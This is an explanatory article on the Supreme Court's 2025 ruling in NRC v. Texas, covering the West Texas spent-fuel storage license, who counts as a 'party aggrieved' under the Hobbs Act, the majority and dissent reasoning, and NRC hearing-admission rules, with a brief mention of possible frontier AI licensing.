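# NRC v. Texas (2025): who may challenge a license in court, and what the rule would mean for frontier AI licenses

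## The waste storage license and the lawsuit over it

In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on who may challenge in court a license that a federal agency has granted to someone else. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States, had licensed a private company to store used reactor fuel in West Texas. The State of Texas and Fasken Land and Minerals, a landowner in the region, sued to cancel the license. The justices held, 6 to 3, that neither could bring the case because neither had become a party to the NRC's licensing proceeding. They did not decide whether the license was lawful.

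The result depended on the wording of two statutes, and Congress could word the next licensing law differently. The case is relevant outside nuclear law because some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would require a government license for the most capable systems, often called frontier models. The United States has no such license yet. Lawmakers who created one would also determine who could challenge it, whether or not they meant to.

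### Spent fuel and where to put it

Reactor operators regularly replace used fuel in the core with fresh fuel. The used fuel, called spent nuclear fuel, is highly radioactive and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), needs to be isolated from the environment for up to a million years. For safety reasons, it usually stays at the reactor for at least five years, in pools or casks. After that, its owner would like to move it, but most American plants have nowhere to send it.

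In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress required the Department of Energy (DOE) to take ownership of utilities' spent nuclear fuel and begin disposing of it by January 31, 1998 (Congressional Research Service, *Consolidated Interim Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel*). The DOE signed contracts with the utilities on those terms, and the utilities agreed to pay fees into a federal waste fund. In 1987 Congress named Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the site of a permanent underground repository. Nevada objected, funding slowed, and the Obama administration suspended the project, on which the government spent more than $15 billion. The first Trump administration asked Congress in three successive budgets for funds to revive it, but Congress did not provide them. Yucca Mountain is still the only candidate site that the law allows. The DOE has never collected the fuel, which puts the government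 in breach of its contracts (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2026).

So the fuel accumulates where it is. The American Action Forum's *Can U.S. Nuclear Waste Management Keep Up With the Nuclear Renaissance?* reports more than 95,000 metric tons at 79 temporary sites, and Patteson (2026), in *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*, reported that the total could nearly double in the coming years. The Texas Tribune, citing the NRC, reported in June 2025 that some plants are running out of room. Others have shut down, and the leftover fuel hinders dismantling them. Science News' *A Supreme Court ruling on nuclear waste spotlights U.S. storage woes* reports that some policymakers favor gathering this stranded fuel from many plants at one interim facility until a permanent repository exists.

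The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 generally forbids private parties to possess nuclear materials without a license. Under regulations it issued in 1980, the NRC grants renewable 40-year licenses to store spent fuel, at a reactor or away from one. The Texas license was the second it granted for a consolidated site of this kind. The first went to a company called Private Fuel Storage in 2006, but nobody built the facility.

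### Licenses, rules and judicial review

An agency like the NRC makes binding decisions in two main ways. In a rulemaking, it writes a general rule for everyone in the field, typically by publishing a draft, taking comments from anyone, and issuing a final text. In a licensing proceeding, it decides whether a particular company at a particular site meets existing criteria in statutes and regulations. The NRC issued the 1980 storage regulations through a rulemaking and granted permission to build in West Texas through a licensing proceeding. Lawyers class licensing proceedings as a form of adjudication because they can resemble a trial, with opponents arguing against the applicant.

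The applicant is a party from the start. An outsider, such as an opponent of the license, becomes a party by intervening, which means asking the NRC for a hearing and being admitted to the proceeding. The NRC's regulations require the petition to include a contention, a specific and supported dispute with the license application. People who do not intervene can still take part, though not as parties. For example, the NRC's *Consolidated Interim Storage Facility (CISF)* mentions public meetings and opportunities to comment on the draft environmental impact statement (EIS), the agency's study of a project's environmental effects.

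Someone who objects to an agency's decision may seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful. The judges consider whether the agency had the power to act and followed the required steps, but they do not choose the site themselves. If the agency fell short, they can vacate (cancel) the license. A challenger needs standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the dispute, and normally also a statute that allows them to sue. The general one is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which lets any "person" aggrieved by agency action seek review unless another statute governs, as one does for NRC licenses.

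The lawsuit involved two statutory provisions. The first, section 2239 of title 42 of the US Code, is part of the Atomic Energy Act and covers proceedings within the NRC. When the NRC is considering a license, it must hold a hearing at the request of "any person whose interest may be affected by the proceeding", and it "shall admit any such person as a party". The second, section 2344 of title 28, is part of a 1950 statute known as the Hobbs Act and covers court review of the agency's final orders. A "party aggrieved" by a final order has 60 days to ask a federal court of appeals to review it, without going through a trial court.

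Congress used the word "party" in both places. If it means the same thing in both, an outsider whom the NRC turns away from the proceeding also cannot challenge the license in court.

### From application to license

Interim Storage Partners (ISP) is a joint venture of two nuclear companies, Orano USA and Waste Control Specialists. Its predecessor filed the original application in April 2016. ISP submitted a revised version in June 2018, and Orano's *Interim Storage Partners submits renewed NRC license application* presented this as a request that the NRC resume its review of the same basic proposal. (The two opinions in the Supreme Court accordingly date the application differently, Justice Brett Kavanaugh's to 2018 and Justice Neil Gorsuch's to 2016.)

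The company wanted to build in Andrews County, near the New Mexico border, beside a site where Waste Control Specialists already disposes of low-level radioactive waste under a Texas license. The county lies in the Permian Basin, the world's largest producing oilfield, which also has aquifers that supply water to dozens of counties. The nearest nuclear power plant is more than 300 miles away, and most other reactors are more than 1,000, so nearly all the fuel would have to travel a long distance.

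The NRC's staff carried out safety and environmental reviews of the application at the same time. The safety review ended in a 366-page report. For the environmental review, the agency had to draft an EIS, invite comments and answer them. Section 2239 also required the agency to offer a hearing, so in 2018 it published a notice inviting anyone whose interest the license might affect to request a hearing and petition to intervene.

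Fasken, which runs cattle and pumps oil and gas on several hundred thousand acres in the Permian Basin, filed a petition raising concerns that included contamination and harm to endangered species. Texas did not file one. The NRC's licensing board heard two days of argument on the petitions. It accepted that the license might affect Fasken's interests but refused to admit the company, finding that it had offered no acceptable contention. The board also rejected several other petitioners. The full Commission affirmed. Fasken filed new motions in the following years, and all of them failed. By Gorsuch's account, the agency ultimately allowed only its own staff and ISP to be heard.

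Anyone could comment on the environmental review. After the NRC released its draft environmental impact statement (EIS) in May 2020, Texas Governor Greg Abbott wrote that keeping spent fuel on a concrete pad in a major oilfield would be dangerous, and asked the agency to deny the license. The state's environmental commission feared that an "interim" site would become permanent because there was nowhere else to move the fuel. Fasken also sent extensive criticisms. The final EIS, released in July 2021, ran to 684 pages, 173 of which summarized and answered public comments, including those from Texas and Fasken. The NRC recommended granting the license. Kavanaugh later pointed out that neither Texas's comments nor Fasken's petition to intervene questioned the NRC's legal power to license a private site away from a reactor. Both later sued on the ground that the NRC lacked that power.

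The NRC issued the license on September 13, 2021. Its *License for Independent Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel and High-Level Radioactive Waste* caps the total spent fuel the site may take in over the license's term at 5,000 metric tons, and expires on September 13, 2061. Gorsuch's figure of "at least" 5,000 metric tons describes what the applicant asked for. When the NRC (2021) announced the license, it explained that ISP planned to reach 40,000 metric tons through seven expansions, each of which would need a license amendment with new safety and environmental reviews. The license did not require anyone to build the site. ISP may not start construction until it has committed funding, and may not start operating until the DOE or the fuel's owners have signed a contract to pay for the storage.

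### The courts disagree

Fasken had two grievances and took them to different courts. It challenged its exclusion from the proceeding in the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, which hears many cases about federal agencies, and lost in January 2023. It did not ask the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court to review that decision, so its exclusion became final.

Texas and Fasken also challenged the license itself in the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas. They argued that federal law does not let the NRC license private storage of spent fuel away from reactors. In August 2023 a Fifth Circuit panel agreed and voided the license, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Supreme Court rules against Texas in interim storage case* (2025). The panel held that the "party" requirement did not bar the suit because a court may hear a claim that an agency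 acted entirely outside its powers (an ultra vires claim), whoever brings it. On the merits, it openly disagreed with *Bullcreek v. NRC*, a 2004 D.C. Circuit decision that had upheld the agency's authority.

The NRC and ISP asked the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the case. The judges refused in 2024 by 9 votes to 7, a close vote that suggests many of the panel's colleagues doubted its reasoning. The NRC and ISP then went to the Supreme Court. The Biden administration filed the government's appeal and the Trump administration continued it, so the NRC's position had support from both parties. Opposition to the storage sites also crossed party lines, led by a Republican governor in Texas and a Democratic governor in New Mexico.

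The Supreme Court heard argument on March 5, 2025, and reversed on June 18. Kavanaugh wrote for a majority that also included Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Elena Kagan, Amy Coney Barrett and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. The Court held that Texas and Fasken had no right to judicial review of the licensing decision because they were not parties to the NRC's licensing proceeding. A party must be either the license applicant or someone who has successfully intervened. Submitting comments or trying unsuccessfully to intervene is not enough. The majority also rejected the ultra vires claim and instructed the Fifth Circuit to deny or dismiss the challenges.

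Texas and Fasken lost because of their status before the agency. Some reports, including the American Nuclear Society's *Holtec pulls out of New Mexico SNF interim storage project* (2025), say instead that the justices found the challengers lacked standing. That is a loose use of the word, and it hides what is distinctive about the case, because a challenger without standing has too little at stake. Gorsuch observed that the majority did not dispute how much Texas and Fasken had at stake, and nothing in Kavanaugh's opinion contradicts him.

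### The question the justices left open

The majority declined to decide whether federal law allows the NRC to license private storage of spent fuel away from a reactor, but it discussed the question at length in remarks that bind no court because the outcome did not rest on them. Kavanaugh wrote that the NRC had for about 50 years read the 1954 act, which lets it license the possession of several kinds of nuclear material, as covering this sort of storage. He argued that Congress knew of the 1980 regulations when it passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act in 1982 and left them alone. The D.C. Circuit had endorsed that reading in *Bullcreek*, and about ten privately owned storage sites without a working reactor exist today. Gorsuch thought it clear that the law does not allow such licenses. He argued that in the 1982 act Congress authorized interim storage at reactors and at federally owned facilities,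 and added that nothing in the act should be read to encourage or authorize it at private sites elsewhere. The 1954 act as passed never mentioned spent fuel, he wrote, and a specific later statute should control a general earlier one. He also disputed the relevance of the ten sites: eight appear to be the grounds of closed reactors, another, in Morris, Illinois, was originally a reprocessing plant, and the one private off-site store that the NRC seems to have licensed under its 1980 rules was never built. These details seriously weaken the majority's appeal to past practice, but they do less to undermine its reading of the text, under which the 1982 disclaimer governs only the 1982 act and leaves any earlier power intact. *Bullcreek* is weaker support than it looks if Gorsuch is right that the parties there conceded the NRC's authority under the 1954 act. Still, six justices signed the remarks,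 and a lower court will not lightly go against them.

### What became of the two sites

On September 22, 2025, the Fifth Circuit dismissed the challenge to the ISP license "as required by the Supreme Court." In that decision, *State of Texas v. NRC*, the three judges defended their court's earlier ruling, writing that the court had "faithfully applied circuit precedent."

The same rule ended a challenge to a second license. In May 2023 the NRC licensed another company, Holtec International, to build a storage facility in Lea County, New Mexico. Fasken and an association of Permian Basin landowners challenged that license too, and the Fifth Circuit voided it in March 2024, relying on its Texas decision. After *NRC v. Texas*, the Supreme Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back. The Fifth Circuit then dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction in a two-page decision, *Fasken Land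 and Minerals v. NRC* (2025), dated October 20.

Beyond Nuclear, an antinuclear group that the NRC had refused a hearing on the Holtec license, took its own case to the D.C. Circuit and lost in 2024. It petitioned the Supreme Court in October 2025, arguing among other things that the NRC had manipulated the hearing process to keep it out. The justices declined the case on January 12, 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Supreme Court nixes Beyond Nuclear’s CISF challenge* (2026). The refusal set no precedent, so the question of the NRC's authority remains open.

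Both licensees won, but neither has a project under way. On the day of the ruling, ISP told reporters that it did not plan to continue developing the Texas site without the state's consent. A spokesman for Abbott responded that the governor would not allow the waste near the oilfield and that building the site would violate state law. Texas legislators had just sent Abbott another bill restating that such waste may be stored only where a reactor operates. ISP still holds a valid license, but it does not appear to have changed its position since.

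Holtec had expected the ruling to restore its license and let the work proceed. But New Mexico had passed a law in 2023 barring storage of high-level waste without the state's explicit consent, and Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham promised to keep the facility out. In October 2025 Holtec and the Eddy-Lea Energy Alliance, the local body that owned the land, called off their agreement. Holtec blamed an "untenable path forward" in New Mexico and said it would look to states more willing to take the fuel. The two partners had earlier discussed letting Holtec look for sites in places such as Colorado and Utah if it agreed to pay half the cost of any lawsuit by the alliance against New Mexico's law. By January 2026 the American Nuclear Society was describing the New Mexico plan as paused.

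Both projects therefore stopped because state opposition continued after the federal lawsuits failed. A state can pass its own laws and hinder a developer for years. Fasken had no comparable means once the courts turned it away.

The federal government has since sought willing hosts. In January 2026 the DOE invited states to bid for Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses, which could include storage and disposal of spent fuel, and by July it had five candidates. Patel (2026) reported on December 3 in *DOE Advances Utah, Tennessee, and Oklahoma to Host-Agreement Talks* that the department had chosen those three states to begin drafting agreements.

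## What makes someone a party

Texas and Fasken lost because the Hobbs Act lets only a "party aggrieved" challenge an NRC license in court. *Reytblatt v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Buckley, 1997), a D.C. Circuit decision, explained that a challenger must have been a party to the agency's proceeding and must also be aggrieved, which means having standing. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) lets a "person" aggrieved sue, so it requires harm but not party status. A rancher who lives next to a licensed site and ignored the whole proceeding could be a person aggrieved by the license, but not a party aggrieved. The majority did not dispute that the license could harm Texas and Fasken, so their case depended on whether they had been parties.

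Justice Kavanaugh's argument for the Supreme Court has four steps:

1. Congress wrote "party" in the Hobbs Act although it had written "person" in the APA four years earlier, so the two words mean different things.
2. "Party" means a party to the proceeding before the agency.
3. Section 2239 of the Atomic Energy Act lays down how an outsider becomes a party to an NRC licensing proceeding: the outsider asks for a hearing and the NRC admits them.
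4. An outsider has no other way to become a party.

Someone who only comments on a license application is therefore not a party, and neither is a petitioner whom the NRC turns away. Justice Gorsuch accepted, for the sake of argument, that "party" means a party before the agency, but disputed that admission under section 2239 is the only way to become one.

### From "person" to "party"

The majority took its reading of "party" from Antonin Scalia, who sat on the D.C. Circuit before he joined the Supreme Court. In *Simmons v. Interstate Commerce Commission*, Scalia (1983) had to decide whether Patrick Simmons could challenge a rule on which he had not commented. The commission had proposed to cut the annual reports that it required, in one notice for railroads and another for trucking companies. Simmons commented only on the railroad proposal, then asked the court to review both final rules.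 He argued that "party aggrieved" should mean the same as "person aggrieved", since otherwise the Hobbs Act would create a "club room" and shelter agency rules from challenge.

Scalia disagreed. Committee reports from both houses show that Congress had the APA in mind when it passed the Hobbs Act in 1950, so he took the change of word as deliberate. To give the change some effect, he read "party" as a party before the agency. Simmons proposed that it meant a party to the lawsuit, but everyone who files a lawsuit is a party to it, so the word would have excluded nobody. Scalia's reading treated agency orders roughly like trial court judgments, which generally only the parties can appeal. He wrote that it was up to Congress to decide whether this was good policy.

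The rule was already ten years old. In *Gage v. United States* (1973), the D.C. Circuit turned away people who had known about a rulemaking by the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, but stayed out of it even though the agency's staff urged them to take part. The Ninth Circuit applied the rule in 1987, in a Sierra Club challenge to the restart of a California reactor. By then, every circuit that had considered the wording agreed, according to a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter (1988).

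Texas and Fasken looked for ways around this. Texas noted that the Supreme Court had once used "aggrieved party" to describe the people who may sue under the APA, as if "party" and "person" were interchangeable. The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Federal Petitioners* (2025) called that a passing shorthand, which seems right. Fasken (2025) cited better evidence. The 1951 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, published a year after the Hobbs Act, defined "party aggrieved" as someone whose right a court's action has "directly and injuriously affected". But that definition would make everyone with a serious enough injury a party, and "person aggrieved" already covers those people. It would erase the distinction that Scalia thought Congress had made on purpose.

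Gorsuch did not take up the dictionary argument. He noted that lower courts had "often assumed" that a challenger must have been a party before the agency, and he was willing to assume it too. So no justice voted to read "party" as "person", and the dissent had to show that Texas and Fasken had been parties to something in the NRC's own proceeding. *Simmons* did not rule this out because, as Fasken observed, Scalia said that a challenger must have been a party before the agency but did not say who counts as one in an NRC licensing proceeding.

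### How an outsider becomes a party

To decide who is a party, Kavanaugh turned to section 2239, under which the NRC "shall admit" as a party any affected person who requests a hearing. He read this to mean that a person becomes a party only after they ask for a hearing and the NRC admits them. Someone who never asks, or whom the NRC refuses, remains a person rather than a party.

Fasken relied on the word "shall" in the statute. It argued that the statute required only that the license might affect its interests, which the NRC had itself found, and that it had asked for a hearing. The demand for a contention came from regulations the NRC adopted decades after the 1954 act, and Fasken argued that the agency could not deny Fasken party status by failing to do what Congress had ordered. The Fifth Circuit panel had also thought that affected interests and some form of participation were enough.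 Judge Edith Jones of that court called it "paradoxical" to use the Hobbs Act to bar Fasken when the NRC had such a broad duty to admit affected people. Even ISP, the license holder, had written in one passage of its brief, which Fasken quoted, that a challenger must be a party or "at least have attempted" to become one.

Gorsuch agreed that Fasken had met the statute's terms. Kavanaugh's reply was that a right to admission is not the same as admission. He compared the position of an outsider to a lawsuit. If the trial judge refuses to let the outsider join, the outsider can appeal the refusal, but cannot appeal the final judgment unless a higher court first overturns the refusal. Fasken had appealed its exclusion and lost. (The majority did not decide whether the NRC may lawfully demand a contention, because Fasken had not raised that point in its appeal.)

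The majority has the better argument on this point. When a statute provides that an agency "shall admit" someone, admission is something the agency has to do, and if it wrongly refuses, the natural remedy is a court order to admit them. The D.C. Circuit took this approach in a 1976 case that Scalia discussed in *Simmons*. The Interstate Commerce Commission had shut a company out of its proceeding, and the court declined to treat the company as a party. But it found the exclusion arbitrary, vacated the commission's order and sent the case back so that the company could be heard.

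The two sides also disagreed about section 2348 of the Hobbs Act, which governs who may join a court case that someone else has started. A "party in interest in the proceeding before the agency" may join as of right. Others "whose interests are affected by the order of the agency" may also join, but not as of right. Fasken stressed that the Supreme Court had recently read "party in interest" broadly in a bankruptcy case. The Department of Justice replied that section 2348 lists affected outsiders separately, which suggests that Congress did not regard them as parties. The Department's reading is more convincing. Under that reading, Congress let affected outsiders support a challenge but not start one. This did little for outsiders in the Texas case, because the NRC had admitted no opponent of the license who could have started a challenge, and ISP had no reason to sue over a license it had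 won.

### Whether there is another way in

The justices disagreed mainly over whether someone can become a party to an NRC licensing proceeding without going through section 2239. Gorsuch thought someone could, and he based his argument on the structure of the proceeding.

Gorsuch started with the license, the order being challenged, and asked what had led up to it. By the NRC's own account, it had to complete the safety review, the environmental review and any hearing before it could decide. The license came as a "package" of documents, which included a finding that the environmental impact statement (EIS) was complete and a record of decision that incorporated the EIS by reference. Gorsuch therefore treated the environmental review as part of the licensing proceeding. The NRC also took public comments in that review, and lower courts had long held that commenting makes someone a party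 to a proceeding of that kind. He cited *ACA International v. FCC*, a 2018 decision of the D.C. Circuit. Texas and Fasken had commented at length, and the NRC had responded to them in the final EIS. In his view, that made them parties to one component of the proceeding, which was all the Hobbs Act required.

Gorsuch found support in *Simmons*, where Scalia had written that challengers must be parties to "any proceedings before the agency preliminary to issuance of its order". Gorsuch italicized "any" and took it to mean that being a party to one part of the proceeding was enough. The word does not support that reading. Scalia was stating a requirement, and the more natural reading is that a challenger must have been a party to whatever proceedings the agency held.

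*Simmons* helps Gorsuch more on another point. Simmons had argued that the railroad and trucking rules came from one proceeding, so his comments on one made him a party to both. Scalia rejected this because the two rulemakings had separate notices, different comments and separate final rules, and neither outcome depended on the other. The NRC's environmental review looks quite different by those measures, because it fed into a single license that the agency could not have issued without it.

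Gorsuch then turned to section 2239 itself, which provides for a hearing "in" a licensing proceeding, and only if someone requests one. A licensing proceeding can therefore take place without a hearing, so the hearing cannot be the whole proceeding. He thought Congress had wanted to guarantee affected people at least one forum in which to address the NRC, but it never said that they must use that forum to become parties.

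Kavanaugh agreed that the hearing is only one part of the proceeding, but he argued that this counts against the dissent. Section 2239 says that the NRC shall admit a person as a party "to such proceeding", not to the hearing, and Gorsuch himself took that to mean the entire licensing proceeding. Congress had therefore specified what makes an outsider a party to the whole proceeding, including the environmental review, so commenting on one part of it does not create a separate kind of party status.

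This is the strongest textual argument in either opinion, but it does not fully support the word "only". A statute that describes one way to become a party suggests, but does not state, that there is no other. The majority's own definition also includes the applicant, who never goes through section 2239's procedure. Nobody doubts that ISP was a party, but that follows from the nature of an adjudication, since the proceeding was about ISP's application. The majority's conclusion therefore rests partly on the comparison between a licensing proceeding and a lawsuit.

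The Department of Justice compared licensing to a lawsuit. It argued that when the NRC considers a license, the agency decides whether one company may do something that the Atomic Energy Act otherwise forbids, much as a court decides a dispute between two sides. Fasken objected that a lawsuit mainly affects the people in it, whereas a license to store nuclear waste affects a wide range of people who are neither the agency nor the applicant. The government replied that court judgments often affect outsiders too, which is why courts allow intervention. That reply is fair, but it supports having an admission procedure more than it shows that Congress made the NRC's procedure exclusive.

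### The majority's fallback

Kavanaugh anticipated the objection in his fourth footnote. He argued that Texas and Fasken would lose even if section 2239 were not the only way to become a party, because commenting on a draft EIS would not make anyone a party to an adjudication. As far as the majority could tell, the contrary view was "unprecedented". He cited appellate decisions that stopped litigants from using environmental claims to avoid a statute that sends review to a particular court.

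Gorsuch replied that the litigants in those decisions had tried to avoid the special review statute by suing under another law, such as the APA, whereas Texas and Fasken were suing under the Hobbs Act itself. The distinction is sound, but he still lacks a precedent for his own position, because the decisions he relied on to show that commenters are parties came from proceedings in which commenting was the only way to participate.

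The closest precedent favors the majority. *Ohio Nuclear-Free Network and Beyond Nuclear v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Henderson 2022) concerned a license amendment that let a plant near Piketon, Ohio, enrich uranium beyond the level its existing license allowed. Two antinuclear groups emailed the NRC's staff a letter arguing that the change would be unlawful and asking for an EIS, but they did not request a hearing. The NRC made a shorter environmental assessment, found no significant impact and granted the amendment. When the groups sued, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because they had never been parties. Henderson added that the environmental nature of their complaint made no difference, because the NRC's rules allow people to raise environmental contentions in a hearing request and the groups should have done so.

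The Ohio groups had a weaker claim to be parties than Texas and Fasken did. They sent one informal letter, whereas Texas and Fasken answered a formal call for comments and received a published response. Still, Henderson's reasoning applies to both situations. Texas could also have raised the environmental objections from its comments in a petition to intervene, and Fasken did file one.

Gorsuch's reading would also have made many people parties. According to Fasken, the NRC received more than 2,500 unique comments on the draft EIS for the Texas site, from states, tribes, companies and thousands of individuals. Any of these commenters could have sued if they had standing, though many would not have had it. Gorsuch conceded that commenting on an EIS may not always be enough to make someone a party, but he said it was enough here because of how the NRC structures its licensing. Borrowing a phrase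 from the oral argument, he called the process "a very strange type of adjudication" that sometimes includes a hearing but always includes a round of public comment.

A commentary in the George Washington Law Review predicts that the dissent will persuade few readers, because the Court reduced the influence of environmental reviews over agencies' licensing decisions in the same term, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. That ruling does not defeat Gorsuch's argument, which depends on the environmental review being a required part of the proceeding, as the NRC said it was, rather than on how much weight it carried in the NRC's decision.

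On balance, the majority's reading is more natural. The NRC had published a notice telling people how to become parties, and it would be odd if others became parties to the same proceeding by answering a different invitation. But the text is less clear than Kavanaugh's tone suggests, partly because of a clause that neither opinion discusses.

### Commenters, protesters and friends of the court

In 1995 the NRC changed its rules on how operators test a reactor's containment, the protective shell around it, for leaks. Zinovy Reytblatt, an expert on such tests, sent in seventeen pages of comments. Among other things he accused the agency of hiding test results, since operators would have to report only failed tests to the NRC and could keep the rest at the plant. A citizens' group called Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy commented on other aspects of the proposal. Both sued. In *Reytblatt*,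 Buckley held that they were "clearly" parties because they had filed comments, and let the group argue Reytblatt's point about reporting although its own comments had not mentioned it. (They lost anyway. Buckley found the comments so general and so abusive that the NRC's brief answer was adequate.)

A comment makes someone a party to an NRC rulemaking but not to an NRC licensing proceeding. Texas argued that this made no sense, since the Hobbs Act uses the same word for both. Kavanaugh called Texas's argument a "lowest common denominator" approach. He wrote that the Hobbs Act covers many kinds of agency action, and that what is enough to make someone a party in one kind of proceeding may not be enough in another. "Party" can still have a single meaning, a party before the agency, even though the steps for becoming one differ between proceedings.

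Kavanaugh wrote that the Atomic Energy Act's hearing provision, section 2239, makes intervention necessary in licensing proceedings, even if something less is enough in rulemakings. But the sentence that requires the NRC to hold a hearing and admit affected people as parties covers both. As Buckley quoted it, it applies to licenses and to "rules and regulations dealing with the activities of licensees". Kavanaugh and Gorsuch both left that clause out when they quoted the section. If "shall admit any such person as a party" makes formal admission the only way to become a party to a licensing proceeding, the same words should have the same effect in a rulemaking. Yet Buckley treated Reytblatt and the citizens' group as parties because they had sent in comments, and *Gage* describes fifteen people who "became parties to the rule-making proceedings and submitted comments".

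The majority could answer that the NRC asks for comments in a rulemaking, but in a licensing proceeding it tells people who want to be parties to petition for intervention. That distinction is sensible, and courts had drawn it before. But it means that the agency's choice of procedure determines who counts as a party, and that the words of section 2239 matter less than Kavanaugh claimed.

The leading statement of the distinction comes from the D.C. Circuit, where Robinson (1987) wrote in *Water Transport Association v. Interstate Commerce Commission* that the participation needed to become a party "varies according to the formality" of the proceeding. In 1981 the Southern Pacific Railroad had asked the commission to let two freight contracts take effect before the end of a thirty-day waiting period. The commission announced that it intended to agree and gave objectors fifteen days to protest.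 An association of water carriers, which competed with the railroads, protested that the public could not see the contracts' main terms. The commission considered and rejected the protest. Robinson held that the association was a party, because the commission had asked for protests rather than petitions to intervene and the association had filed one. The association still lost, because the court concluded that the law on railroad contracts, which Congress had passed to help railroads compete, did not protect the interests of their rivals. It had met the party condition but failed the other one, the reverse of what happened to Texas and Fasken.

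Kavanaugh and Gorsuch could both use Robinson's opinion. Robinson wrote that where an agency requires people to intervene in order to participate, those who did not seek to intervene, or who sought to and failed, cannot sue. The NRC's hearing has such a requirement. He also wrote that in looser proceedings, such as the NRC's environmental review, a full presentation of views can be enough. He did not have to consider a licensing proceeding that contains both. Gorsuch applied the looser standard to the environmental review. The majority applied one standard to the whole proceeding, and the phrase "such proceeding" in section 2239 is a reason for doing so.

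*NRC v. Texas* does not change Robinson's holding. Kavanaugh said that something less than intervention may be enough in rulemakings "or perhaps certain less-formal agency adjudications". He did not say which adjudications, but obvious candidates would be those in which the agency simply invites objections and then rules on them, and those in which it tells outsiders that they need not intervene. Scalia noted in *Simmons* that the D.C. Circuit had faced that second situation in a 1974 case under the Natural Gas Act, which also required challengers to have been parties. The agency had called petitions to intervene unnecessary, and the court did not hold it against the challengers that they had asked for a rehearing instead.

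Kavanaugh compared people who comment on an EIS to an amicus curiae, or friend of the court, an outsider who files a brief to inform the judges. An amicus does not become a party to the lawsuit, even if the court asked for the brief. Similarly, he wrote, Texas and Fasken had only given the NRC information and views to consider. The comparison is apt if a licensing proceeding resembles a lawsuit, but it cannot show that the two are alike. Reytblatt was a party even though he, too, had given the NRC information and views to consider.

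### The fox and the henhouse

Gorsuch argued that when a statute can be read two ways, courts should choose the reading that allows judicial review. He cited *Bowen v. Michigan Academy of Family Physicians* (1986), in which the Supreme Court described a "strong presumption that Congress intends judicial review of administrative action". Overcoming that presumption takes clear and convincing evidence, and he found none in the Hobbs Act or section 2239. He also cited *Kucana v. Holder* (2010), an immigration case in which the Court declined to let the executive branch remove cases from the courts by its own decision without a clear statement from Congress. Fasken had made a similar argument by quoting Kavanaugh, who wrote in a 2019 opinion on a different Hobbs Act question that there was no basis for reading a silent statute to "close-the-courthouse-door".

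Gorsuch argued that the rule in *Kucana* exists to keep an agency from deciding who can challenge its work in court, which he compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. He wrote that Congress had told the NRC to admit as a party anyone whose interests a license might affect. Instead, by his account, the NRC wrote restrictive admission rules, used them to keep out Fasken and every other outside petitioner, and then told the courts that only people it had admitted could sue.

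Others had made the same complaint before the ruling. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. State of Texas* (2025), an amicus brief that Gorsuch cited, quoted Judge Jones's warning that under the government's reading the NRC "controls the courthouse door". Fasken quoted a 1989 decision in which the First Circuit told the NRC that it could not avoid review of its decisions by refusing to make Massachusetts a party.

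Kavanaugh did not discuss *Bowen* or *Kucana*. He could have replied that *Bowen* was about whether courts could review a type of agency action at all, while NRC licenses are plainly reviewable and the dispute was over who could ask for review. *Kucana* is harder to set aside, because it dealt with an agency's power over access to the courts. Kavanaugh did answer that concern, writing that the charge that the NRC alone controlled access to judicial review "rings hollow". Anyone the NRC refuses to admit as a party can ask a court of appeals to review the refusal, as Fasken had done.

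Court review of refusals answers the objection that nobody supervises the agency's decisions about whom to admit, but it does not fully answer a narrower complaint. A court reviewing a refusal considers whether the petitioner should have been admitted as a party, and may never consider whether the license was lawful. If it upholds the refusal of every opponent, as happened in the Texas case, no one who wants to challenge the license can raise that question. Pacific Legal Foundation's *What the Court got wrong in NRC v. Texas* makes this point about the NRC's authority to license private storage away from reactors. That authority may now go untested, though a future opponent who gained admission could still raise the issue.

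Academic criticism has focused on the majority's method. The Regulatory Review's *A Merits Non-Dodge* (2025) describes the majority's reasoning as a series of "formalist moves" and says that the Court deferred to the NRC's internal procedural rules. The first description is fair, but the second goes too far. The majority accepted the NRC's standards for admission as they stood because Fasken had not challenged them when it had the chance, and it did not rule that they were correct or entitled to respect.

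Texas is a poor example of the danger Gorsuch described, because the state never asked to intervene. The commentary in the George Washington Law Review points out that Texas could even have asked late, since the NRC's rules let anyone intervene after the deadline for good cause. The commentary calls this a "relatively low bar", which is hard to reconcile with the NRC's rejection of every outsider who did petition. Fasken is a much better example. It petitioned repeatedly, but the requirement to offer an acceptable contention kept it out.

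## How the NRC decides whom to admit

The NRC kept Fasken out of the licensing proceeding under 10 C.F.R. § 2.309, which requires an outsider to have standing and to raise at least one admissible contention. Fasken had standing, but the NRC accepted none of its contentions.

Section 2.309 is in Subpart C of the NRC's hearing rules, which covers all contested adjudications, according to eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability*. The NRC created the subpart through *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004), a rule meant to fit hearing procedures to different types of license. An NRC planning paper for the subpart explained that its admission standards would carry over the standing and contention requirements of an older section, 2.714.

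### From the hearing notice to a ruling

The process starts when the NRC publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, offering a hearing on an application. Under the rules that governed ISP's application, outsiders normally had 60 days to respond. They had to address both standing and contentions in a single filing, as the law firm Pillsbury explained in its comments on a later reform. The applicant and the NRC's staff, which often opposes petitions, then had 25 days to answer, and the petitioner had seven days to reply.

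A licensing board then rules on the petition. Its members are administrative judges with legal or technical training who work for the NRC but do not take part in the staff's review. If the board denies the petition, the petitioner can appeal to the commissioners who head the agency.

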